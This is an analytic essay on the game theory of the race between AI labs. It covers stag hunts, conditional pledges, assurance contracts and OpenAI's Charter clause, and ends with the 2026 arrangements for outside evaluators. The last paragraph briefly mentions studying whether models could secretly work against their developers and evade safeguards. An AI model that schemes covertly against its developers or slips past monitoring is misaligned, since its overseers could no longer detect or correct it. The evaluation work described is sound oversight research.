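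A lone builder then expects (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD*. This is negative, which makes the game a stag hunt, when *d* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. (Grace's 45% is slightly lower than 50% because building also reduces the builder's payoff in her model.) The essay uses this result against the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that mutual restraint makes no sense unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

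The formula also applies to a lab run purely as an investment. If winning is worth nine times what the company can lose, the company should race against a careful rival as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 90%.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, seems from its title to disagree. In its model, two countries race to build AGI, and exactly one of them will win. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The winner gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Both countries lose *c* if either accelerates.

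If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter, two baseline countries expect 6 each. A country that accelerates alone expects 8 − *c*, so it gains only if *c* is less than 2. In general, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *c* is less than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). When *c* is greater, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

They did not give a probability of catastrophe at which the game changes, because *c* is the expected loss. A 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 20 makes *c* equal to 2, and so does a 50% chance of one in which each loses 4.

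| Model | The careful choice | *R* | *T* | *P* | *S* | A stag hunt when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-or-suicide race (2022) | Not building | 0 | 9 − 20*d* | −1 − 10*d* | −10 | *d* is between 45% and 90% |
| LessWrong essay (2026) | Not building | 0 | (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD* | −*dD* | −(1 − *d*)*W* − *dD* | *d* is above *W* / (*W* + *D*) |
| RAND, with the numbers above (2025) | Building more slowly | 6 | 8 − *c* | 6 − *c* | 4 − *c* | *c* is above 2 |

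The RAND report and the LessWrong essay have opposite titles but very similar mathematics. In both, the game is a stag hunt once the danger that racing creates outweighs what a player gains by racing alone. In the RAND report, Abraham and colleagues expected countries to keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the risks and have ways to coordinate. This expectation is a judgement about what governments currently believe, not a result of the equations. The essay reaches its more hopeful conclusion by assuming that a catastrophe is much worse than victory is good, and by citing lab leaders who have publicly taken the danger seriously.

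Being careful means different things in these models. The careful player builds nothing in Grace's games and the LessWrong essay, but in the RAND model builds AGI more slowly, which is closer to what people asked of the labs before 2023.

Abraham and colleagues also considered a race that lasts for many rounds, in which countries profit from their AI before anyone reaches AGI. AGI probably won't arrive in any given round, so its expected gains and losses matter less in each one. Suppose there is a 10% chance of AGI per round and *c* is 3, a value that made the earlier game a stag hunt. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual caution is an equilibrium only if racing against a careful rival earns at most about 0.11 in extra profit per round. When AGI seemed remote, a small commercial advantage could therefore have tempted a lab to race even if its leaders took the eventual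 danger seriously.

A stag hunt doesn't make cooperation likely either. In the LessWrong essay's model, the trust threshold is (1 − *d*)*W* / *dD*. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt when the probability of catastrophe, *d*, is 10%. At 11%, a lab must still be 90% confident that its rival will cooperate. The threshold falls to 63% at 15% and to 44% at 20%. According to the essay, verification and assurance are the hard part.

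It also argues that fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. This is correct, because a lab that expects its rival to hold back isn't afraid of losing to it. But fear of losing raises the trust threshold. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the threshold rises from 44% to 62% if losing is three times as bad as winning is good.

If losing is *less* bad than winning is good, premise 1 may fail. Suppose a lab leader expects to be as well off as today if a rival wins, and thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 5%, that leader prefers a race to nobody building, and two such leaders would be in Deadlock.

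### A lab that trusts itself more than its rivals

All three models assume that racing is equally dangerous whichever player does it. People who run labs may disagree, especially if they founded their lab because they didn't trust the existing ones.

Suppose again that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that both labs put its probability at 20% whichever of them wins. In units of *W*, a lone racer expects 0.8 − 1.8, or −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get if neither built, so the game is a stag hunt. Now suppose each lab still puts the risk from its rival at 20%, but thinks its extra care reduces the risk from its own system to 5%. It then expects 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.5, from racing alone. Both labs now prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each would race even if it knew the other would hold back, so assurance can't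 stop them.

Grace considered a version of this argument in which the rival also has worse values, or is more likely to permanently lock in foolish ones. She doubted the difference would be large. She thought that a rival who controlled a very capable AI would probably have about as good a chance as anyone of using it to create a good future. Her reply seems stronger for rival labs than for rival countries, since the labs recruited from the same pool of researchers and many of their staff knew one another.

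A rival's precautions also remove part of the reason for distrusting it. If lab A wants to win because lab B is careless, it has less reason to overtake B once B tests its systems properly and releases them more slowly. This holds only if the labs agree to build carefully, as in the RAND model, rather than to build nothing. It also doesn't apply to a leader who simply wants to be the one in control.

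### The same argument about states

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) made a similar case about the United States and China, using two assumptions taken from people who favour racing. The first is that artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this, behave rationally and put their own survival first.

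Katzke and Futerman argued that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating if these assumptions are true. A state that expected to be permanently at its rival's mercy might attack the rival's data centres before the system was finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. And the few people in charge of the system might be able to overthrow their own democracy. Each state would therefore prefer not to build superintelligence if the other held back too. They called this a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt.

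In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. By their definition of a trust dilemma, the remaining payoffs should be 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for a state that holds back alone. The trust threshold is then only 1/9, or about 11%. They don't give a probability of catastrophe at which the game changes type, because they think any non-negligible risk would be enough. A state that cares only about survival gains nothing from racing if the other state holds back.

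Another of their examples implies a much higher threshold. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States would choose to build. Holding back would be the better choice only if the chance of China building were below 10%, so the United States would need to be more than 90% confident that China would hold back too. The amount of trust that states need in a trust dilemma can therefore be very small or very large.

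Only part of this argument carries over to labs. Losing control would threaten a company as well as a state, but one lab can't bomb another's data centre. A founder might also see concentrated power as part of the reward. And companies don't generally put survival first, since investors who own many companies may be happy for each to take large risks.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also modelled states, but allowed one to be ahead. They assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. Depending on how bad losing control would be and how large the lead is, both states pause, both race, or they face a trust problem in which either outcome is stable. In a fourth case, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the state behind it races because it sees a chance to catch up. If labs behaved similarly,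 premise 2 could be true of the leading lab and false of the one behind it.

### Premise 3: a lone careful lab loses out

The case for this premise rests mostly on the commercial costs of precaution and the advantages of being first. If a rival causes a catastrophe, the careful lab suffers along with everyone else. In the RAND model, a country facing an accelerating rival incurs the loss *c* whatever it does, so slowing down unilaterally only reduces its chance of being first.

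However, Askell and colleagues listed several ways a company may benefit from entering a market after the leader. It can use the leader's research without paying for it, it knows more about what customers want and what regulators will require, and it may adapt more easily. If these benefits outweigh the disadvantages of being late, *S* is higher than *P*, and a lab does better by being careful even when its rivals race. If premise 2 also holds, the labs are in Harmony and never needed assurance. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledged that a large second-mover advantage would change their game.

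This objection is stronger for a short delay than for a long one. A lab that releases a product six months late may learn from its rival's mistakes, but one that falls several generations behind may lose the staff and funding it would need to apply those lessons and catch up. The evidence Askell and colleagues cited came from markets in general, so it doesn't show which of these situations an AI lab would be in.

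Grace had another reason to doubt the premise. She built a spreadsheet in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and some of its safety work also makes the other player's AI safer. In one of her examples, half of each player's safety work carries over to the other, and an AI that nobody has made safe has only a 7% chance of destroying the world and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. There, the opponent puts everything into speed, and a player that puts everything into safety gives up an even chance of winning.

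The player still does best by working only on safety. This brings the likely winner halfway to full safety, which is worth more to the player than an even chance of winning with an unsafe AI of its own. Grace warned that her models probably weren't very good and that small changes in the numbers could reverse the answer. The example also requires the racing opponent to use what the careful player discovers. That could happen with published safety research, but a lab that delays a release or tests its own system doesn't make its rival's system safer. So Premise 3 is more likely to be true of testing and delay than of research.

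The premise could also fail if each extra racer adds to the danger. Abraham and colleagues assumed that one accelerating country causes as much risk as two, but listed this as an assumption that future work might change. In the example above, suppose one racer creates an expected loss of 3 and two create a loss of 6. A country facing a racer then gets 1 by holding back and 0 by racing too, so it should hold back even if the other doesn't. Whether labs were in this position depends on whether they thought a second careless developer would make a disaster much more likely or only change who caused it.

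### Premise 4: the labs know each other's preferences

Lab leaders had some evidence about one another's views on AI risk. Grace observed that many people from the AI safety community had gone on to work on AI capabilities, and that some now ran organisations devoted to that work. Presumably they already thought AI was risky. But a leader can be sincerely worried about AI and still prefer to win, so even a rival known to take the danger seriously may not satisfy premise 2.

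Uncertainty about each other's payoffs can stop two labs from cooperating even when both have stag-hunt payoffs. Suppose each lab has the payoffs of the running example, with its trust threshold of 2/3, but thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is in a Prisoner's Dilemma and will race regardless. Neither can be more than 60% confident that the other will cooperate, so both race. If each thought the chance was only 20%, cooperation would be possible, although each would still have to expect a rival with stag-hunt payoffs to cooperate.

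Askell and colleagues described how different views of the risk could produce this kind of distrust. A company that thinks a system is fairly safe sees little harm in continuing after others have slowed down. A more cautious company can foresee this and becomes less willing to slow down first. It also expects more harm if the less cautious company gets ahead. The RAND model leaves this problem out because it assumes that both countries have the same information and assess the risks the same way, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations.

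Katzke and Futerman thought that two rational states would need little verification, because each would only have to show that it was reliably rational. This seems too optimistic, because distrust alone can lead rational players to race in a stag hunt.

On the other hand, labs don't have to know each other's preferences in detail. If lab B has tested its last four systems thoroughly, lab A can reasonably expect it to test the fifth without knowing whether B acted out of conscience or fear of being sued. Premise 4 is therefore stronger than the argument requires, provided that A can observe what B did. B's record is a weaker guide to how it will handle a single decisive system, because it may act differently when more is at stake.

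### Premise 5: the labs mean the same thing by precaution

Askell and colleagues defined responsible development as keeping the risk of harm to a level most people would consider tolerable, with enough evidence to support the risk estimate. Two labs could both accept this definition and still disagree about whether a particular system met it.

The labs could also disagree about what action was called for. Grace used "slowing down dangerous AI" to cover slowing progress in general, moving effort from dangerous work to other work, and halting certain kinds of work until there was strong confidence in their safety. A lab that had moved a fifth of its researchers to safety might think it was doing its share, while a rival waiting for it to halt a project would think the first lab was racing.

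Some people thought that going faster was safer. Grace had heard people argue against slowing down on the grounds that rapid work now would make later progress smoother, and that safety research is most useful just before a dangerous system arrives, so researchers should get close to one and then stop. A lab that believed this could build larger systems as quickly as possible and sincerely regard it as a precaution, but its rivals would see only that it was building larger systems.

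This kind of disagreement is especially damaging in a stag hunt because each lab's willingness to cooperate depends on what it thinks the others are doing. Askell and colleagues noted that there may be no bright line between keeping an unclear agreement and breaking it.

But the labs could have agreed on one specific act, such as waiting a fixed number of weeks between finishing a system and releasing it, while still disagreeing about the rest. A clear minimum would also have allowed fewer of the small evasions that benefit a lab in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. Roussel and colleagues found a trust problem between states partly because they replaced that model's sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing.

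A clear minimum can make premise 2 easier or harder to satisfy, depending on how much it slows a lab down. In the RAND example, a slow country's chance of being first fell from one half to one quarter, and *c* had to exceed 2 for the game to be a stag hunt. That threshold would be 0.4 if being careful lowered the chance only to 45%, and 3.6 if it lowered the chance to 5%. The same labs could therefore be in a stag hunt over a month of testing and a Prisoner's Dilemma over a five-year pause. But short tests also remove less risk than long halts, so precautions that cause less delay aren't automatically better.

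### What evidence would decide between the readings

Neither the labs' competitive behaviour nor their own descriptions of it can settle whether they were in an assurance game. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast may not be in the racers' own interests, even if they openly say they are racing.

It would be more useful to know how each lab's leaders would have answered three questions in private:

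| Game | What would you do if you were certain your rival would be careful? | What would you do if you were certain your rival would race? | Would you accept a rule that made everyone careful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Be careful | Race | Yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Race | Race | Yes |
| Chicken | Race | Be careful | Yes, if the alternative was for both to race |
| Harmony | Be careful | Be careful | Yes, but it wouldn't be needed |
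| Deadlock | Race | Race | No |

Public answers, especially to the first question, would be poor evidence. Even a lab that meant to race would promise to be careful if its rival was careful too, because a rival that believed the promise might slow down. Support for regulation is more informative about the third question, but a yes to that question rules out only Deadlock.

Internal plans, board minutes and messages between executives would be better evidence, particularly if they showed a lab changing its plans after hearing about a rival. Suppose a lab had scheduled three months of testing and cut it to three weeks when it heard that a competitor was about to release a similar system. This would suggest a stag hunt, since a lab in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have had no reason to schedule the extra testing. If a lab learned that a competitor had delayed a release and brought its own forward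 to take the market, premise 2 would be false for that lab.

Leaders' private estimates of the chance of catastrophe would also help, with separate figures for their own systems and their rivals'. If a leader thought a catastrophe was nine times as bad as winning was good, an estimate of 20% for every lab would point to a stag hunt, while 20% for rivals and 5% for the leader's own lab would point to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Surveys usually ask for a single figure for the danger from AI in general, which isn't enough to distinguish between these cases.

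These beliefs would have to be held by whoever could delay a release. At DeepMind or OpenAI, that may have been the larger company behind the lab. A lab's founders might have been willing to delay if a rival was being careful, while the company paying for their computers was not.

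## Pledges that depend on what the others do

A lab that is willing to be careful, but not alone, can say so publicly and invite its rivals to do likewise. How well this works depends on the wording. Suppose the precaution is two months of testing before every release. Lab A could commit itself in four ways:

| Kind of pledge | What lab A promises | What A owes if no other lab joins |
|---|---|---|
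| Unconditional | To test for two months | Two months of testing, alone |
| Conditional | To test for two months if lab B does | Nothing |
| Matching | To test for two months, now that B has promised to | The case doesn't arise, since B has already promised |
| Assurance contract | To test for two months once four labs have signed | Nothing |

If lab A pledges unconditionally to test, it gets its worst payoff if lab B races anyway, but in a stag hunt B will also test if it believes the pledge. A conditional pledge removes A's exposure but reassures B less, because B can't be sure A will accept that the condition has been met. A lab that matches a rival's pledge is still exposed, but less than one that pledges unconditionally, because the rival could be embarrassed by breaking its own promise.

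An assurance contract puts the condition into a single document, so neither lab has to interpret the other's promise. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use this kind of contract when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

### Two labs waiting for each other

Suppose lab A promises to stop a dangerous project once lab B has stopped its own, and B makes the same promise about A. As long as neither has stopped, neither is obliged to, so both labs can go on racing for years without breaking their promises.

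If each lab promises to stop "once" the other has stopped, the promises rule out both labs stopping, because each would have to stop after the other. If each instead promised to stop *if and only if* the other stopped, both could stop, but the promises would also be kept if neither did. These two outcomes are the equilibria of the original stag hunt, so the promises would not settle which one the labs reach.

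The labs can fix this by making each pledge conditional on the other labs signing, rather than on their stopping. A might promise to stop on 1 April if B has signed the same promise by 1 March. A can safely sign first because it owes nothing if B never signs, and the common date means that neither has to stop before the other. With more labs, the pledge can require a minimum number of signatures. For example, once at least four of five labs have signed, all the signatories stop thirty days later. A lab that thinks its own restraint is pointless unless at least three others join can insist on a minimum of four.

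B may sign and then keep racing, but A can limit the damage by making its own pledge lapse if B breaks its pledge. Suppose the labs play the running example over several periods, each notices a breach after one period, and both race after a breach. Let *q* be A's confidence that B will honour the pledge. With one period, *q* must be above the usual 2/3 for honouring the pledge to be better for A. With two, A's expected total is 6*q* + 2 if it honours the pledge and *q* + 4 if it breaks it, so honouring is better when *q* is above 40%. With four, the threshold falls to about 22%. A short pledge that the labs keep renewing therefore takes much less trust than a single promise to stop for good, provided that A can notice a breach (the problem of verification) and that one period of racing doesn't decide the outcome.

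### Paying the labs to sign

Under an ordinary assurance contract, a lab that expects too few others to sign has nothing to lose or gain by signing, so it may not bother. To fix this, Alexander Tabarrok (1998) proposed in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* that the organiser pay a bonus to those who sign if too few do.

Suppose five households each value a flood wall at 100, and the wall costs 400. A contractor offers to build it for 90 per household if all five sign. If fewer than five sign, nobody pays, and the contractor gives 5 to each household that signed.

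- If the other four sign, a household gets 100 − 90 = 10 by signing and 0 by refusing, because its refusal would sink the project.
- If any of the other four refuses, a household gets 5 by signing and 0 by refusing.

Each household does better by signing, whatever it expects its neighbours to do, which is why Tabarrok called the contract *dominant*. All five sign, so the contractor makes a profit of 50 and never pays the bonus. Without the bonus, the second comparison would be 0 against 0, and a household that expected failure would have no reason to sign.

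The same device works on two labs. Suppose a contract obliges both to take precautions if both sign, and leaves both free to race otherwise, with a bonus of 0.5 for a lab that signs alone. The payoffs from the running example become:

| | Lab B signs | Lab B doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A signs** | 4, 4 | 2.5, 2 |
| **Lab A doesn't sign** | 2, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Signing gives a lab 4 instead of 2 if its rival signs, and 2.5 instead of 2 if its rival doesn't, so the trust threshold of 2/3 disappears. A sponsor's bonus would only have to make up for the downsides of signing a contract that failed, such as legal fees and some embarrassment. It wouldn't have to cover the cost of the precautions, because a lab that signs alone never takes them.

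The table would look the same for labs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since no lab in the table races against a careful rival. Once both labs have signed, a lab with stag-hunt payoffs will keep the contract willingly, but a lab in the Prisoner's Dilemma would get 5 by breaking it, so somebody has to enforce it.

With more labs, it is harder to choose how many must sign. If there are five labs and all must sign, any one of them can block the contract. A lab that knows a rival will refuse can then sign just to collect the bonus, so its signature doesn't show whether it wants to be careful. If four signatures are enough, the fifth lab can leave the others to bind themselves. It would still sign if it had stag-hunt payoffs, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma it would stay out and race.

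No one seems to have published a proposal for a dominant assurance contract between AI labs before 2023, and even proposals for ordinary assurance contracts were rare. *Coordinated Pausing*, published in 2023, came closer with a scheme in which developers would pause work when a model turned out to have dangerous capabilities. In one of its four versions, participating developers agree collectively to pause under certain conditions. In another, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, and all of them pause if any model fails. In both versions a test result triggers the pause, so labs don't get stuck waiting for each other to pause first.

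### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made the best-known conditional pledge of the period in its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018. OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about the last stages of AGI development becoming a race without time for adequate precautions. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This pledge was more specific than the Asilomar Principles of 2017, which asked developers in general not to cut corners on safety.

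The promise binds only OpenAI and names no one else who could demand that OpenAI keep it. OpenAI did say, when it set up its capped-profit company in 2019, that investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter ahead of their financial stakes. But agreeing not to object if OpenAI steps aside does not give an investor a way to make it step aside.

OpenAI did not specify exactly what would trigger its pledge. It said that it would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements" and that a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Someone would have to decide what counts as success and estimate the chance of it for a rival's unfinished and largely secret project. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and people could argue for years about whether a given system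 qualifies.

No outside body has a say, so OpenAI presumably decides whether the conditions are met. It would have to find that a competitor was ahead of it and also that the competitor was safety-conscious and shared its values. A lab's leaders have obvious reasons to reject either finding. If two labs had both adopted the clause and each had a 60% chance of success within two years, each could sincerely conclude that it was ahead and that the other should assist it.

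The clause places no obligations on the other lab, which doesn't have to slow down, share its results or make the same promise in return. Since OpenAI expected to negotiate each case, a rival could presumably also refuse the help, and might do so if it was worried about its secrets.

The clause therefore suits a stag hunt poorly, because there the labs need a promise to be careful if others are careful. It is more like a way out of Chicken, because it specifies who should yield. It might still have made a race less dangerous. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that learns it is behind has a reason to take more risks, but a lab that keeps this promise would leave the race. A rival might also invest in safety to qualify for OpenAI's help. However, OpenAI owes nothing under the clause until AGI is about two years away, and whoever gets ahead first gains the most from it.

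OpenAI has never publicly invoked its pledge to stop competing. This doesn't prove bad faith, as the condition may never have been met. If it was ever close to being met, it was probably in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive was warning that AI systems had begun to help build their successors. OpenAI responded by offering to match one of Anthropic's safety measures, but it did not offer to stop competing.

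By then the clause's status was unclear. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles, which put much more emphasis on the economic benefits of AI than the Charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*. In *openai updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, index.vn reported that the new document no longer mentions stepping aside, and took this to mean that OpenAI would put its competitiveness first if necessary. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the clause intact. OpenAI does not appear to have formally withdrawn the promise, but a rival would find it hard to rely on.

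### A smaller prize for the winner

Labs can also make promises that change the payoffs of the race. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that companies commit in advance to give away a large share of any profits from AI so large that only a breakthrough that transformed the economy could produce them. The report was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, but a smaller prize also gives labs less reason to cut precautions.

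The model in the LessWrong essay on the AI race can be used to estimate the effect. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. A clause that makes the winner give away half of its gains lowers that threshold to about 5%, if the winner places no value on what happens to that half. At an 11% chance of catastrophe, the clause also lowers how confident a lab must be that its rival will cooperate, from 90% to 55%, even if losing is as bad as before.

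Losing might be less bad under the clause, since the loser would share in what the winner gives away. In the 2013 race model, this means lower enmity. For two teams that don't know their capabilities (with *μ* at 1), cutting enmity from 1 to 0.75 would reduce the chance of disaster from 50% to 33%. Bova, Müller and Harack extended that model to study the clause. They found that companies would benefit from joining under a wide range of conditions, and would join more often when the competition was more dangerous.

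A lab takes little risk by signing such a clause alone, because it pays only if it wins. This is a large advantage over a pledge to delay, which costs a lab money from the first day. But the clause applies only to profits above a very high threshold. It does nothing about the ordinary commercial advantage of releasing a product first, and a founder who wants control or fame gives up neither by signing. It is also hard to believe that a company that had just become richer than most countries would pay if it didn't want to.

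No leading lab is known to have signed a Windfall Clause before 2023. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns came closest, since returns above the cap were to go to its non-profit parent.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, looks for a way to make restraint worth more rather than victory worth less. It takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency and its central idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to pursue them and get help with civilian nuclear power. In the AI version, the leader of a race shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology.

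Stafford and Trager explain why the leader cannot use cash to get the laggard to stop racing. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can keep the money and go on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, and the leader knows that the laggard will do so if the sharing stops.

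Whether the leader and the laggard can make a deal therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap between them. If modest advances in AI bring little benefit, a leader can persuade a distant laggard to stay out. If they bring more, and the stakes of being first to transformative AI are high, the leader will make a deal only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat. In some conditions, the gap must be neither too small nor too large for a deal to happen.

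Stafford and Trager also found that these bargains can survive imperfect monitoring. In many cases, a leader can hide a discovery from the laggard only by not selling anything based on it. Their basic model, however, assumes that each side knows exactly what the other is doing. It also leaves out investment in safety, although they expected a deal to reduce the pressure to cut corners.

The players in Stafford and Trager's model are states, and the bargain would be harder for companies. A government might share a technique with another country and still protect its own market, but a lab that shares its research with a competitor gives away what it sells. Under OpenAI's Charter, the lab that is behind would help the leader and get nothing in return. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares techniques with the state that is behind, which gives both sides a reason to keep to the bargain.

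### Why reciprocity fails when the prize is near

The simplest conditional policy requires no negotiation. A lab is careful in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts tested this policy in *To regulate or not*, using a model of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to adopt the strategies of those who do better. Each developer is always safe, always unsafe, or *conditionally safe*, which means it follows this policy.

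A race takes *W* steps. Besides the safety cost *c* and the unsafe speed *s* already described, the model has a benefit *b* for each round and a much larger prize *B* for finishing first. Developers who tie share the benefit or the prize. A setback wipes out everything a developer has earned, and its probability is *p* for a developer that is always unsafe. An unsafe developer may also be found out in any round and earn nothing for that round. In the main examples, *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *s* is 1.5 and *B* is 10,000.

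The outcome depends heavily on the length of the race. The prize is worth 100 per step in a race of 100 steps, far more than the 4 that developers compete for in each round, but only 0.01 per step in a race of a million steps. With a setback risk of 60%, unsafe developers dominate the short race, while safe and conditionally safe ones dominate the long race.

Reciprocity fails in the short race because retaliation comes too late. In the first round, an unsafe developer covers 1.5 steps and a conditionally safe one covers 1. From the second round on, both are unsafe and equally fast, so the first stays half a step ahead and takes the whole prize unless it suffers a setback. In a long race, half a step costs the conditionally safe developer very little, and two developers of this kind can collect the benefits of mutual safety for a long time. (Han and colleagues also found cases in which long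 races had the opposite problem, with developers being more careful than was good for their average payoff.)

The paper derives two thresholds for short races. Developers are better off on average if all of them act safely when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but they do so only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. The paper calls the range between them the dilemma zone, where no developer acts safely even though all would prefer safety.

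Counting only the final prize, we can work out which game the developers are playing. Two safe developers expect half the prize each, so *R* is 0.5. A safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one, so *S* is 0. An unsafe developer gets the prize with probability 1 − *p*, and gets it *s* times as soon, which makes *T* equal to *s*(1 − *p*) per unit of time. *P* is half of that. At a speed of 1.5, this gives:

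| Risk of a setback | Game | What developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's Dilemma | Unsafe |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt with a trust threshold above one half | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt with a trust threshold below one half | Safe |

The dilemma zone is therefore partly a Prisoner's Dilemma and partly a stag hunt in which racing is risk-dominant. Developers could escape through assurance alone only in the stag hunt part. Han and colleagues recommended regulation for the whole zone. With more than two developers, the zone grows and the safe region above it disappears, because at least one of them is more likely to be unsafe and win.

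Stafford and Trager objected that this kind of model doesn't represent the choices of strategic actors and relies on a process like natural selection to weed out unsafe developers. Real labs look ahead, and there are too few of them for much selection. A failure may also hurt everyone, leaving no survivors to learn from it. Han and colleagues did check what happens when a setback also hurts the other developers in the race, and their thresholds for the short race didn't change.

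In a later paper, *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-regulation in AI Development* (2022), the same four researchers modelled developers who could choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely. Other developers or an institution punish those who signed and then acted unsafely, but not those who never signed. They found that this arrangement led to good outcomes in every kind of short race they considered. Punishing all unsafe behaviour did not, because it also slowed developers down when the risks were low and speed was beneficial.

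The punishment works like the regulator's fine that turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt or into Harmony, except that a lab can be punished only if it has made a promise. Unlike retaliation in the race, it can still hurt a lab that has already won. The result offers little support for pledges without a penalty, which are the kind labs have mostly made.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic made an unconditional pledge and OpenAI matched it the same day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and he proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether it followed its own safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and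 limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. The second step would be a much greater burden on a lab, and Amodei made it depend on coordination across the industry. He begins with a precaution that a lab can take alone and uses it to make later promises easier to check.

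*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed two and a half hours after the essay appeared that the labs needed to "pace the frontier". Elon Musk had already endorsed the essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so that evening. Altman went further than either, calling the first step a "great idea" and saying that OpenAI would also take it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before it addressed safety.

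We would expect one lab to match another's promise this quickly in a stag hunt, where one lab's visible precaution makes precaution the other's best response. But we would also expect it if the promise required little of the labs, or if both were trying to avoid something worse. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The two labs' actions over the following weeks are better evidence.

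Even that evidence is hard to separate from government pressure. At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that it included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord gave each lab a reason to admit outsiders regardless of the other lab's promise.

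Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company that was already its business partner. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) noted that a group of evaluators had warned against such commercial ties. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

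Anthropic gave METR fairly generous terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings, but it could require narrow redactions, which METR was free to question in public. Other evaluators had less freedom, and those at the lowest of three levels needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

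OpenAI took longer. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with assessors.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own task. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, assessors may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

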